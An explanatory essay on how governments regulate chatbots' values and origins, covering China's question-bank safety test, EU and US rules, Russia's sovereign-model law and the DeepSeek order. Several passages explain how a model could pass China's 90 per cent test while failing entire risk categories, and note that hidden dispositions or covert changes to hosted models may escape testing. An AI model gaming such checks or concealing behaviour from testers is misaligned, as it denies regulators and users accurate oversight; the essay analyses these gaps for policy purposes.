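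Enforcement of the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. OpenAI and a two-person company in Lisbon have the same duty, and an official can check whether either complies by opening its chatbot.

Our imaginary country could copy the scope of the AI Act almost word for word, so that the founder law covered any chatbot whose answers people read there. It would then have to decide whether to exempt open-source software. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or come under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. If the founder law copied the exemption without any such exceptions, it would not cover an insulting chatbot released under an open-source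 licence.

The law may still be harder on foreign developers, but they can respond by hiring local experts and changing their models, whereas they can't change where they come from.

### Choice and competition

The American opponents of a ban also had economic reasons. In July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against cutting off access to foreign open models. Schnapper-Casteras reports that the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products. The signatories called a ban a "tax on intelligence" that competitors abroad would not face. A small country would have more to lose, since it may have no domestic model to fall back on. Even if it has one, excluding models by origin may leave its citizens with only one or two local products, whose makers would have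 little reason to improve them.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also opposed a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable ones. It argued that forbidding American businesses to use these models would not prevent misuse, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Similarly, using a ban on foreign models to enforce the founder law would mostly restrict law-abiding companies, which would not build a product that mocks the founder even without the ban.

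Most of these people have a stake in the outcome. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and the companies that signed the letter want cheap models. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and although it supports neutral testing, it also wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, neither of which is a neutral measure. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, similarly rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, but calls for the government to "go on offense" against the companies that make them. The full article, in Just Security, gives two practical reasons to test first. A ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and without published evidence it looks arbitrary to businesses and allies.

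The American proposals also have the advantage of covering fewer models than the founder law would. They would test only the most capable models, which is sensible if the danger is a biological weapon. But a small, cheap model can generate insults to the founder as well as a large one can, so a rule on cultural values has to cover nearly every chatbot on the market. In China, which has such a rule, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing process by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 435 applications built on top of models already on file.

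### How China turns values into a test

In China, a developer must clear a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Just Security notes that this applies to both foreign and domestic developers. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what the developer should check. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

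The standard divides "safety" into 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism, or spreads false and harmful information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or region of origin. The third covers five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and the fourth covers seven violations of other people's rights, such as defaming a person's honour. The fifth covers inaccuracy and unreliability, which matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

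To test for these risks, a developer writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw questions at random from each bank.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks: at least 50 questions for each of the 17 in the first two groups, and 20 for each of the others | 1,000 for people to grade, and 1,000 for software to grade | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, under both kinds of grading |
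| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history, customs, heroic martyrs and nine other subjects, with at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

If a law only punished insults, the easiest way to comply would be to make the chatbot refuse every question that mentions the founder. The third bank prevents this. Under a test like China's, our imaginary country could put "Write a song mocking the founder" in the second bank and "Why did some people oppose the founder's land reform?" in the third, and a developer would have to build a model that can tell them apart. The test doesn't open every subject for discussion, because the state also influences which questions go into which bank. Euronews (2024) reported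 that China's most popular chatbots declined questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

The standard also tests what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so a developer can't reach 90 per cent by putting a filter in front of a model that fails. The standard calls for filters and staff who monitor the service as well, but the model must pass without them. The founder law could be more lenient and accept a filter.

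#### How much a model can get wrong

The 90 per cent applies to the whole sample, and the standard does not ask testers to draw a fixed number of questions on each risk or set a separate pass mark for each. This leaves a lot of room. Suppose a developer writes exactly 2,000 general questions, 50 of which concern harm to the national image. If the model gets all 50 wrong and everything else right, it should score about

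$1-\frac{50}{2000}=97.5\%$

which is a comfortable pass. It could fail completely on three of the eight risks in the first group and still expect 92.5 per cent. The refusal test is tighter. With 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, a model that never refused questions on one risk would score about 96 per cent and usually pass, but a model with two such gaps would score about 92 per cent and usually fail.

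This is a serious weakness for the founder's country, which cares about one value in particular. If insults to the founder were one risk among 31, a chatbot could insult the founder at every opportunity and still pass. The country could set a pass mark for each risk, but twenty questions are too small a sample to reveal much about how a model behaves in millions of conversations.

#### Who does the testing

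*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft, reports that developers run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but people in the industry said almost nobody did. The draft did not call for testers to try to trick the model into misbehaving, and it was a recommended standard with no legal force of its own.

In practice, developers have to do more than the standard requires. The authorities run their own tests before approving a service, and Euronews reported that officials ask models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. According to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with compliance, provincial regulators often want higher scores than those in the standard. It recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 general questions, where the draft required 2,000, and refusing at least 97 per cent of the questions in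 the second bank. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000.

So part of the real test is unpublished, and a developer can't be sure in advance that its model will pass. Some secrecy is useful, because developers could otherwise train a model on the questions. But a regulator that keeps the questions secret can also make them harder for companies it dislikes, and then the rule is no longer neutral.

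#### The rule on training data

The standard covers training data as well as outputs. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content carries any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the developer may not use the source. A "source" can be an entire website, so if 6 per cent of a foreign newspaper's articles harm China's national image, the developer may not use its football reports or recipes either. The developer checks each source again after collection and then filters everything that remains.

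This is a process rule because it applies even if the finished model would have passed every test without it. Bit Wise reports that Chinese analysts call the theory behind it "safe in, safe out". Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the theory may work better for specific facts than for attitudes. The standard also includes a mild rule on the origin of the data, which tells developers who use foreign text to combine it "reasonably" with domestic text but gives no ratio.

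Chinese companies have responded by arguing for conduct rules. In April 2024, the technology company Alibaba asked the government to avoid excessive control over training data and to address most of the remaining risk by restricting outputs. The data rules are also hard to enforce, because officials can check a model's answers without the developer's help but usually have to rely on the developer's account of what it was trained on. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirement to trace where data came from was hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal the data they weren't supposed to use.

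The rules have also moved towards regulating what a model does. An earlier technical document required companies that built on somebody else's model to use one already on file with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough and showed that the result complied. The 2024 draft dropped this requirement.

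### American principles without a pass mark

The United States also has a rule about the values in AI models, but it covers only models the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets out two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the output, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

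The detailed guidance followed in December, from Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum by the White House budget director. Agencies must ask a vendor for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

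An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same request about a politician from each party. But neither the order nor the guidance sets a passing score. If a model praises Democrats in 60 per cent of test cases and Republicans in 50 per cent, the agency has to decide for itself whether the model is neutral.

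This vagueness was partly deliberate. The order told the budget office to "avoid over-prescription" and to let vendors comply in different ways. A test like China's would require someone to write thousands of political questions and decide which answers were acceptable, and many Americans would object to their government doing that. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models function in the private market.

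The principles are hard to enforce without a pass mark, however, as Hickok argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). The guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, does not mention independent testing, and sends users' complaints to the vendor. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the major developers already had contracts. The government kept expanding its use of Grok even after Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office that the model was neither objective nor neutral, citing outputs that made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust.

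The opposite danger is that an official could use a vague principle to punish a company for other reasons. A contract clause that the government's purchasing agency proposed in June 2026 would reduce this risk. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a vendor would owe the costs of removing its model only if it had received specific written notice of the violation and failed to correct it. The government would also have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the decision. The clause also gives preference to models from American companies, so it combines a conduct rule with a provenance rule. The December guidance also lets agencies ask which training took place abroad and what changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

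### Can anyone write a culture down?

The objection that a culture's values are too subtle and contested to put into a legal text is much stronger against some kinds of conduct rules than others.

A prohibition can be precise. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the practices prohibited by the AI Act as contradicting certain EU values. The ban on images without consent covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, which rules out cartoons. The regulation lists the body parts that count as intimate and allows for medical uses. It counts making an existing nude photograph more revealing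 as "manipulation", but not brightening it.

The law also does not demand a perfect model. A developer is in breach if the system is meant to produce such images. If the system has other purposes, the developer is in breach only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This gives developers less certainty than China's 90 per cent but much more than the American principles. It also makes developers responsible for keeping up with new safeguards, whereas a fixed percentage would soon be out of date.

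Our imaginary country could write the founder law in the same way. It could define an insult as abuse of the founder's person, exclude translation, quotation and historical research, and require reasonable safeguards against any other abuse. Some cases, such as a satirical novel, would still be hard, but courts have had to deal with cases like these for years when applying the insult law to newspapers and comedians.

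An ideal is much harder to turn into a test. A passage in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it vital to develop AI "in accordance with Union values". Nobody could tell from that sentence alone whether a particular chatbot passes. The "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" in Russia's new law pose the same difficulty. China's government has an official list of twelve core socialist values, including harmony, patriotism and friendship, and it has proposed requiring humanlike AI systems to "espouse" such values, as Scientific American reported. But the eight entries in the first group of GB/T 45654-2025 are all things that a model must not write. A model that showed no patriotism or friendship could pass if it also answered the questions it was supposed to answer.

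A rule worded as a prohibition can still be vague, however. "Harming the national image" could cover a joke about train delays. Developers write the question banks, so they have to guess what the rule forbids, and a cautious company will probably interpret it strictly. In practice, the banks then define the rule. Bit Wise notes that monthly updates let the banks keep up with changes in censorship, so the definition can change without anyone amending the standard.

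Some of what people value in their culture would not fit into any list of violations. A society may expect a younger person to disagree with an older one indirectly, or expect a host to offer food three times before accepting a refusal. A chatbot that doesn't account for these customs may repeatedly give tactless advice without breaking any law. A government could test a chatbot's knowledge of etiquette by grading its answers to written questions. It is harder to specify a test of whether the chatbot follows a custom when nobody has asked about it.

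### Disagreement within a society

Even if a government can write its values down, the whole society may not share them. The United States reversed its official position on AI and equality in less than two years. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 warned that irresponsible use of AI had worsened existing inequities, and stressed accountability for discrimination. Brookings, another think tank, described President Trump's view as "the inverse". His order of July 2025 called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies and used it as an example of the dogmas that models must not favour. The December guidance, which restated the principle, and the contract clause proposed in June 2026 both left the example out. A developer trying to respect American values could therefore have received three different descriptions of them from the same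 government, and perhaps half the population would have disagreed with whichever one was in force.

Some people conclude that the state should not choose a model's values, beyond setting a few outer limits. Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" have suggested several ways for one model to serve people who disagree. It can set out the range of reasonable views and leave the reader to judge. It can answer from a perspective the user chooses, so a monarchist and a republican get different answers. Or it can express each view as often as people in the population hold it. If 60 per cent of citizens admire the founder, 35 per cent are indifferent and 5 per cent are hostile, the stance probabilities that Bhatia and colleagues measure would be 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

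On this view, it doesn't matter much that nobody can codify a culture, because users know their own values better than a ministry does and can correct a chatbot that gets them wrong. The American order already allows this approach by exempting judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A conduct rule could do the same by requiring developers to let users choose a perspective and to tell them which one they are getting. Compliance with such a rule would also be easier to test than a model's neutrality.

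Governments that want culturally specific values can fairly reply that someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, which is again a choice of values. User choice also works only if the value concerns the user alone. It suits a religious family that wants a chatbot to follow its dietary rules, but it can't enforce a law against insults, because the law is meant to stop the person asking for the insult. A student who wants a song mocking the founder, for example, would choose the irreverent setting.

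The state can combine the two approaches, though, by prohibiting a short list of outputs, with definitions as careful as those in the EU's ban, and leaving everything else to developers and users. This is probably the most defensible kind of conduct rule. It would satisfy a government that mainly wants to stop chatbots from insulting the founder, but a government that wants them to make people love the founder would need to control far more of what they write.

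## The case for regulating where a model comes from

In 2024 Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, told an international forum that ChatGPT and GigaChat, a chatbot from the Russian state bank Sberbank, had "a different understanding of good and evil", according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (2026). If he was right, a list of forbidden outputs would miss most of what worries him, because ChatGPT's outlook would influence its advice about marriage, money and history, and hardly any of that advice would break a rule.

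Governments with this worry often want to control who makes a model or what goes into it. Some of their arguments support rules about the developer's nationality, while others support rules about the model's lineage.

### A developer has to obey its own government

A company has to obey the government of the country where it has its offices and staff. Our imaginary country can fine a foreign developer or block its chatbot, but the developer's home government can raid its offices and jail its managers. If the two governments want opposite things, the developer will probably obey its home government.

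The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this argument in July 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order, which warns that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence agencies extensive authority to get into private companies' infrastructure. DHS was mainly worried about stolen data, but a government with that much power over a company could also tell it what its chatbot should teach. If the neighbour whose schoolbooks call our founder a war criminal ordered its leading AI company to repeat the charge, the company would have to comply even if it had no wish to offend anybody.

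Domestic developers have to obey a government too, so excluding foreign companies doesn't free chatbots from government pressure. Supporters would say that pressure from their own government is more acceptable, because citizens can vote that government out. In a country where they can't, some people may prefer a chatbot developed under a different government.

### A hosted model can change after it passes a test

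A hosted chatbot might behave quite differently a few days after it is tested, whereas a toy's lead content stays the same. The chatbot's developer can retrain it, rewrite its system prompt or replace it with another model, and people outside the company may not find out.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, raised this problem in June 2026 when it asked for comments on a contract clause for AI. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA asked whether the clause dealt with changes to a foreign-owned or foreign-controlled model that could "covertly affect" the government's data, outputs or decisions while the contractor stayed the same.

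People who prefer conduct rules can answer that the regulator should test again. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, would also have given contractors seven days to report any change that materially increased bias. They would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try each major new version for thirty days before they retired the old one. These duties would work well with an honest developer but badly with one whose government had ordered it to hide the change. Repeated tests would then help only if they revealed the new behaviour.

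The problem goes away if a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, even one trained in China, because the copy changes only when the ministry changes it. A ministry that buys a chatbot from a domestic company still has the problem if the company forwards every question to a model hosted abroad. So this argument supports a rule about who runs a model more than a rule about who trained it.

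### Some dispositions may escape testing

In 1996 the European Union banned exports of British beef because of BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle that can also kill people who eat infected meat. No test could detect the disease in a living animal, so officials went by the country it came from. Britain later killed the recent offspring of infected cows, including those that looked healthy.

Supporters of provenance rules can argue that AI regulators are in a similar position. A tester can ask a model thousands of questions and still miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, or a slant too slight to notice in any one answer. Some traits can even pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data. If tests miss these problems, a model's history may be the best warning available.

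This argument concerns a model's lineage, so a rule based on ownership would serve the argument poorly. The rule would allow a domestic company's product even if it were a fine-tuned version of the neighbour's model. It would also exclude a model that a company in the neighbouring country had trained from scratch on our country's archives, even though that model has no suspect ancestor.

A lineage rule has to set a limit on how much influence from other models is allowed, though. Many developers train on other models' outputs, and the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text. A rule against any trace of the neighbour's models could exclude nearly everything on the market. Officials could allow a small trace, but they would need to know how much is harmless, and they wanted a lineage rule because they couldn't test for that.

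### Dependence on foreign models

A country might object to depending on foreign models even if they all revered its founder. Once its schools, courts and ministries rely on a foreign chatbot, the supplier can raise the price, forbid certain uses or leave. The supplier also decides how the chatbot answers by default. OpenAI's policy for its models, for example, contains root rules that no customer can override and that the country's citizens can't vote to change. These rules may be good, but people who govern themselves usually want some say over their schools and courts, even if foreigners could run them well.

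In her Small Wars Journal article, Anna Varfolomeeva traces Russia's version of this idea to the 2011 Moscow protests, which convinced President Putin that Western values had become a means of destabilizing his government. By 2014, Russia's military doctrine treated information activity that undermined the country's "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. Varfolomeeva also points out that a network connected to a pro-Kremlin blogging operation used ChatGPT to write material for foreign audiences, although Russia was moving to restrict it at home.

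Dependence on foreign models is a good reason to have a domestic one but a weaker reason to exclude the foreign ones. A state can pay for a national model and still let people choose which model to use, as South Korea is doing with a publicly funded contest among developers. A state that bans foreign models before it has a good one of its own may become less independent, because its companies and universities will fall behind.

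### Values, security and industry

Governments often give several reasons for the same provenance rule. One way to tell them apart is to ask how the rule should treat a chatbot run from abroad that praises the country's founder and a domestic one that mocks him.

| Aim | Foreign chatbot that praises the founder | Domestic chatbot that mocks the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Protect national values | Admit | Exclude |
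| Protect secrets and critical systems | Keep out of sensitive work | Admit, if its servers are secure |
| Help domestic AI companies | Exclude or tax | Admit |

Ownership is a sensible test for helping domestic industry and a rough one for security. It can give the wrong answer about a model's values, but a government could still use it to protect local values if such errors were rare. How rare they are depends on how well a model's origin predicts its values.

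### Russia's sovereign and national models

Russia's law pursues all of these aims at once. The Digital Development Ministry's first version, published in March 2026, was much stricter than the law Putin signed in July. For a model to qualify as "sovereign" or "national," its developer would have had to train it in Russia, on Russian data and with Russian citizens doing the work. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* also describes an even stricter "trusted" category, which the authorities had planned to use for government systems and critical infrastructure.

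Companies replied that no Russian model met all the conditions for sovereignty, because they all used foreign components and open datasets. They also predicted higher costs, slower product launches and development moving abroad, Meduza reports. Experts told the newspaper *Izvestia* that many Russian AI services ran on open foreign models such as DeepSeek's, so a ban on foreign models would have shut down working products. The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. It removed the "trusted" category and the conditions on training data and developers' citizenship, though the developer still had to be a Russian company.

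The final law doesn't ban foreign models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain that developers of sovereign and national models are entitled to state support, such as money, property and guarantees. From 1 March 2027 the government may also name cases in which people can use only these models. The explanatory note to the bill mainly mentions state information systems, but the list could be longer. Systems that already contain a large model on that date and keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to switch.

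A sovereign model must still have exclusively Russian components, which seems odd given the companies' complaint. But an industry source told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model qualified as sovereign and that of Yandex, a Russian technology company, as national. Perhaps open datasets no longer count as foreign components. If so, officials can make the category stricter or looser by changing what counts as foreign.

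The duty to respect traditional values survived, although critics had questioned it too. Only developers who want sovereign or national status have to pass the check on values, so Sberbank must satisfy the government about GigaChat, while Russians can use DeepSeek at home without any such check. Outside the cases that the government reserves, the law seems better suited to supervising Russian developers than to keeping out foreign values.

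### The American government as a customer

In the United States, the origin rules in force mostly concern what the government buys. GSA's contract clause is the broadest. Its March draft required contractors and their suppliers to use only AI systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also barred any AI component that a foreign company made or controlled, which could have excluded an American chatbot with one French component.

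GSA rewrote the clause in June and issued a final version in the autumn. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 October 2026. The clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's normal regulations, so GSA could use it at once and leave formal rulemaking for later. The requirements on models' behaviour also changed, as Will describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

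| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | American systems only, with no foreign components | Contractors "maximize" their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control; incidental foreign components may stay if they pose no security or control risk | Requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control remain, but contractors need not pass them down to fully open models or open-source components |
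| Behaviour | Truthful and neutral, with no favour to "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Truthful and neutral, without that example | Reasonable efforts to make answers factual and objective; no explicit ban on building in ideological judgments |
| Power to suspend | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The government also kept its right to test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", so GSA did not treat American origin as a substitute for checking behaviour.

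The exception for open models fits the argument from lineage quite well. Under the clause, a model is fully open only if the public can inspect its architecture, parameters, code and training data. Anyone who doubts such a model can examine its history without trusting the developer. A model released with only its parameters does not qualify, which excludes most of the popular Chinese models.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. An Nvidia executive wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it sells chips to people who run open models, but the remark also makes sense if the main worry is leaked data.

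The June requirements also met a practical objection. They had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers who had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move towards judging foreign ownership by risk but called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model.

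#### The DeepSeek order

The order against DeepSeek is much firmer. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, unless they obtain an exception. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also reports that DHS issued the order on 24 July 2026 but published it only in October. The order doesn't cover the agencies' national security systems, though a law of December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use on such systems in the intelligence agencies.

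The order uses both kinds of provenance rule. It names a Chinese company and its affiliates, and it also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is a test of lineage. If an American company downloads DeepSeek's weights, fine-tunes them and runs the result in Virginia, agencies probably have to remove that product too.

DHS's reasons support the first part better than the second. According to Bot Mutiny, DHS warned that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that its apps may send sensitive data there, and that security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. A product that runs DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia doesn't need the Chinese servers or the app. The warning that still applies is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a possibility, not a finding. None of these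 reasons concerns the model's values.

The lineage part will also be hard to enforce, because agencies may not know which products contain a DeepSeek model. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls this a major tracking challenge and adds that private and personal use are not affected.

### Wider restrictions that Washington shelved

The Trump administration has considered going much further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025:

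- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- It could also restrict Chinese open-source models under its powers over supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for this.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office could publish a warning that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
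- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

The liability proposal is the closest to a conduct rule. The model's origin would trigger the duty, but a careful company could meet that duty and carry on. Even so, officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four proposals.

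Some of those officials later left, and interest revived in July 2026 when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading American developers and wrote that they wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic, at least, had publicly opposed a ban on open-weight models. But a source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, the leading labs or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

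In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It relies on voluntary cooperation and does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Kyle Chan of Brookings said the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, so it is hard to encourage open models while discouraging Chinese ones. Officials were still discussing Chinese models separately. A formal ban may not be necessary, since another source thought purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure were already pushing American companies away from Chinese models.

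Congress has considered a general ban for federal agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council list AI from countries such as China and Russia, and would bar agencies from using it, with some exceptions. The administration has already taken this step against one company under an existing law, when DHS acted against DeepSeek on the same council's recommendation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists only one AI bill as enacted, and it concerns sexual images. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

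### Europe's rule on training abroad

The EU's AI Act contains a lineage rule that covers training anywhere in the world. Copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders, so American law governs the copying of a French newspaper's archive onto a computer in California. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs.

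According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty applies equally to developers of any nationality, including OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and open-weight models are not exempt. But two models that give identical answers can be treated differently under it if only one developer respected the opt-outs.

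Rules about where a model comes from work best when the wrong happens during training. An author who refused permission to train on a book has a complaint even if the model never repeats a line of it, and testing the model's answers would not settle that complaint. A community that keeps certain ceremonial songs secret might object to training on recordings of them for the same reason.

The duty requires a developer to have a policy, but not to prove that it cleared every work in its data. The legal force of the statement about training abroad is open to dispute because it appears only in the preamble, which can help a court interpret the Act but can't create a duty by itself.

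Still, an owner may have no remedy without such a rule. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the judge held that the finished model was not an infringing copy.

### Why origin rules keep getting softer

Russia and the United States both started with strict origin rules and then relaxed them. The simplest explanation is that the countries most worried about foreign models also need them. If Russia had plenty of purely Russian models, it could easily have required Russian data, but it would also have had less reason to worry. The United States is in a similar position because American companies use Chinese models, which are cheap and nearly as good as domestic ones.

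Strict bans on foreign components also turned out to exclude domestic products. Russian developers would have failed the Russian test, and American contractors use open-source software from all over the world. These companies could tell officials exactly what they would lose, while the people who might benefit from a more Russian or more American chatbot had no comparable product to point to.

Governments may have softened some of these rules for reasons that have little to do with origin. They often publish an ambitious draft and weaken it after hearing from business, and GSA also weakened its conduct rules. Russia, however, dropped its demand for Russian data but kept its demand for Russian values. The retreats show that strict origin rules are expensive, at least for now, but not that conduct rules are always easier to keep.

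The DeepSeek order is an exception that fits this explanation. It concerns one company, American agencies have many other models to choose from, and an agency that needs DeepSeek can ask for an exception. Russia's power to reserve certain uses for its own models could work similarly. A state can more easily adopt an origin rule when it is the customer and has a good substitute.

### When the risk is a domestic company

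Anthropic is an American company and would pass almost any nationality test the US government might set, but the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions.

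On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

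The ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic was dangerous, because courts tend to defer to the government on national security and one of the three judges disagreed. The government's argument is nearly the same as the one against foreign hosted models, except that no foreign government is involved. The developer can still affect the model and may want something the customer doesn't. GSA's March draft addressed a similar worry by forbidding AI systems to refuse a request because of the developer's own discretionary policies, and it applied to American developers.

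Nationality is a poor guide to the risk that a developer will influence how its model behaves. When a military runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't change the model later, although it may have hidden something in it beforehand. The developer of a domestic hosted model can change it while the military is using it. Nationality still matters, because the US government has many ways to pressure Anthropic and very few to pressure DeepSeek. Anthropic can also challenge the government in an independent court.

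Our imaginary country might therefore do better to ask who could change a chatbot's answers about the founder next month, who could order them to do it, and whether anybody would notice. By this test, a foreign open-weight model running on the ministry's own servers could be a better choice than a domestic chatbot whose owner has just fallen out with the government. Finding out who controls a model would be more work than looking up a developer's owners in a company register, however, because officials would need to know who holds the passwords.

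## Whether a model's country of origin predicts its values

A government that excludes foreign models to protect local values assumes that those models have different values from domestic ones. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing American and Chinese models. The two groups give much the same answers about morality but quite different answers about Chinese politics.

### Moral attitudes

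For *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well 36 statements describe them, for example that children should learn loyalty to their country. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, in which respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable things like divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are. Each model answered every question twenty times in English and twenty times in Chinese. The researchers compared the average answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,000 for the second, roughly half Chinese and half American.

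Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero. They then measured how closely a model's answers matched a person's with cosine similarity:

$\cos(a,b)=\dfrac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$

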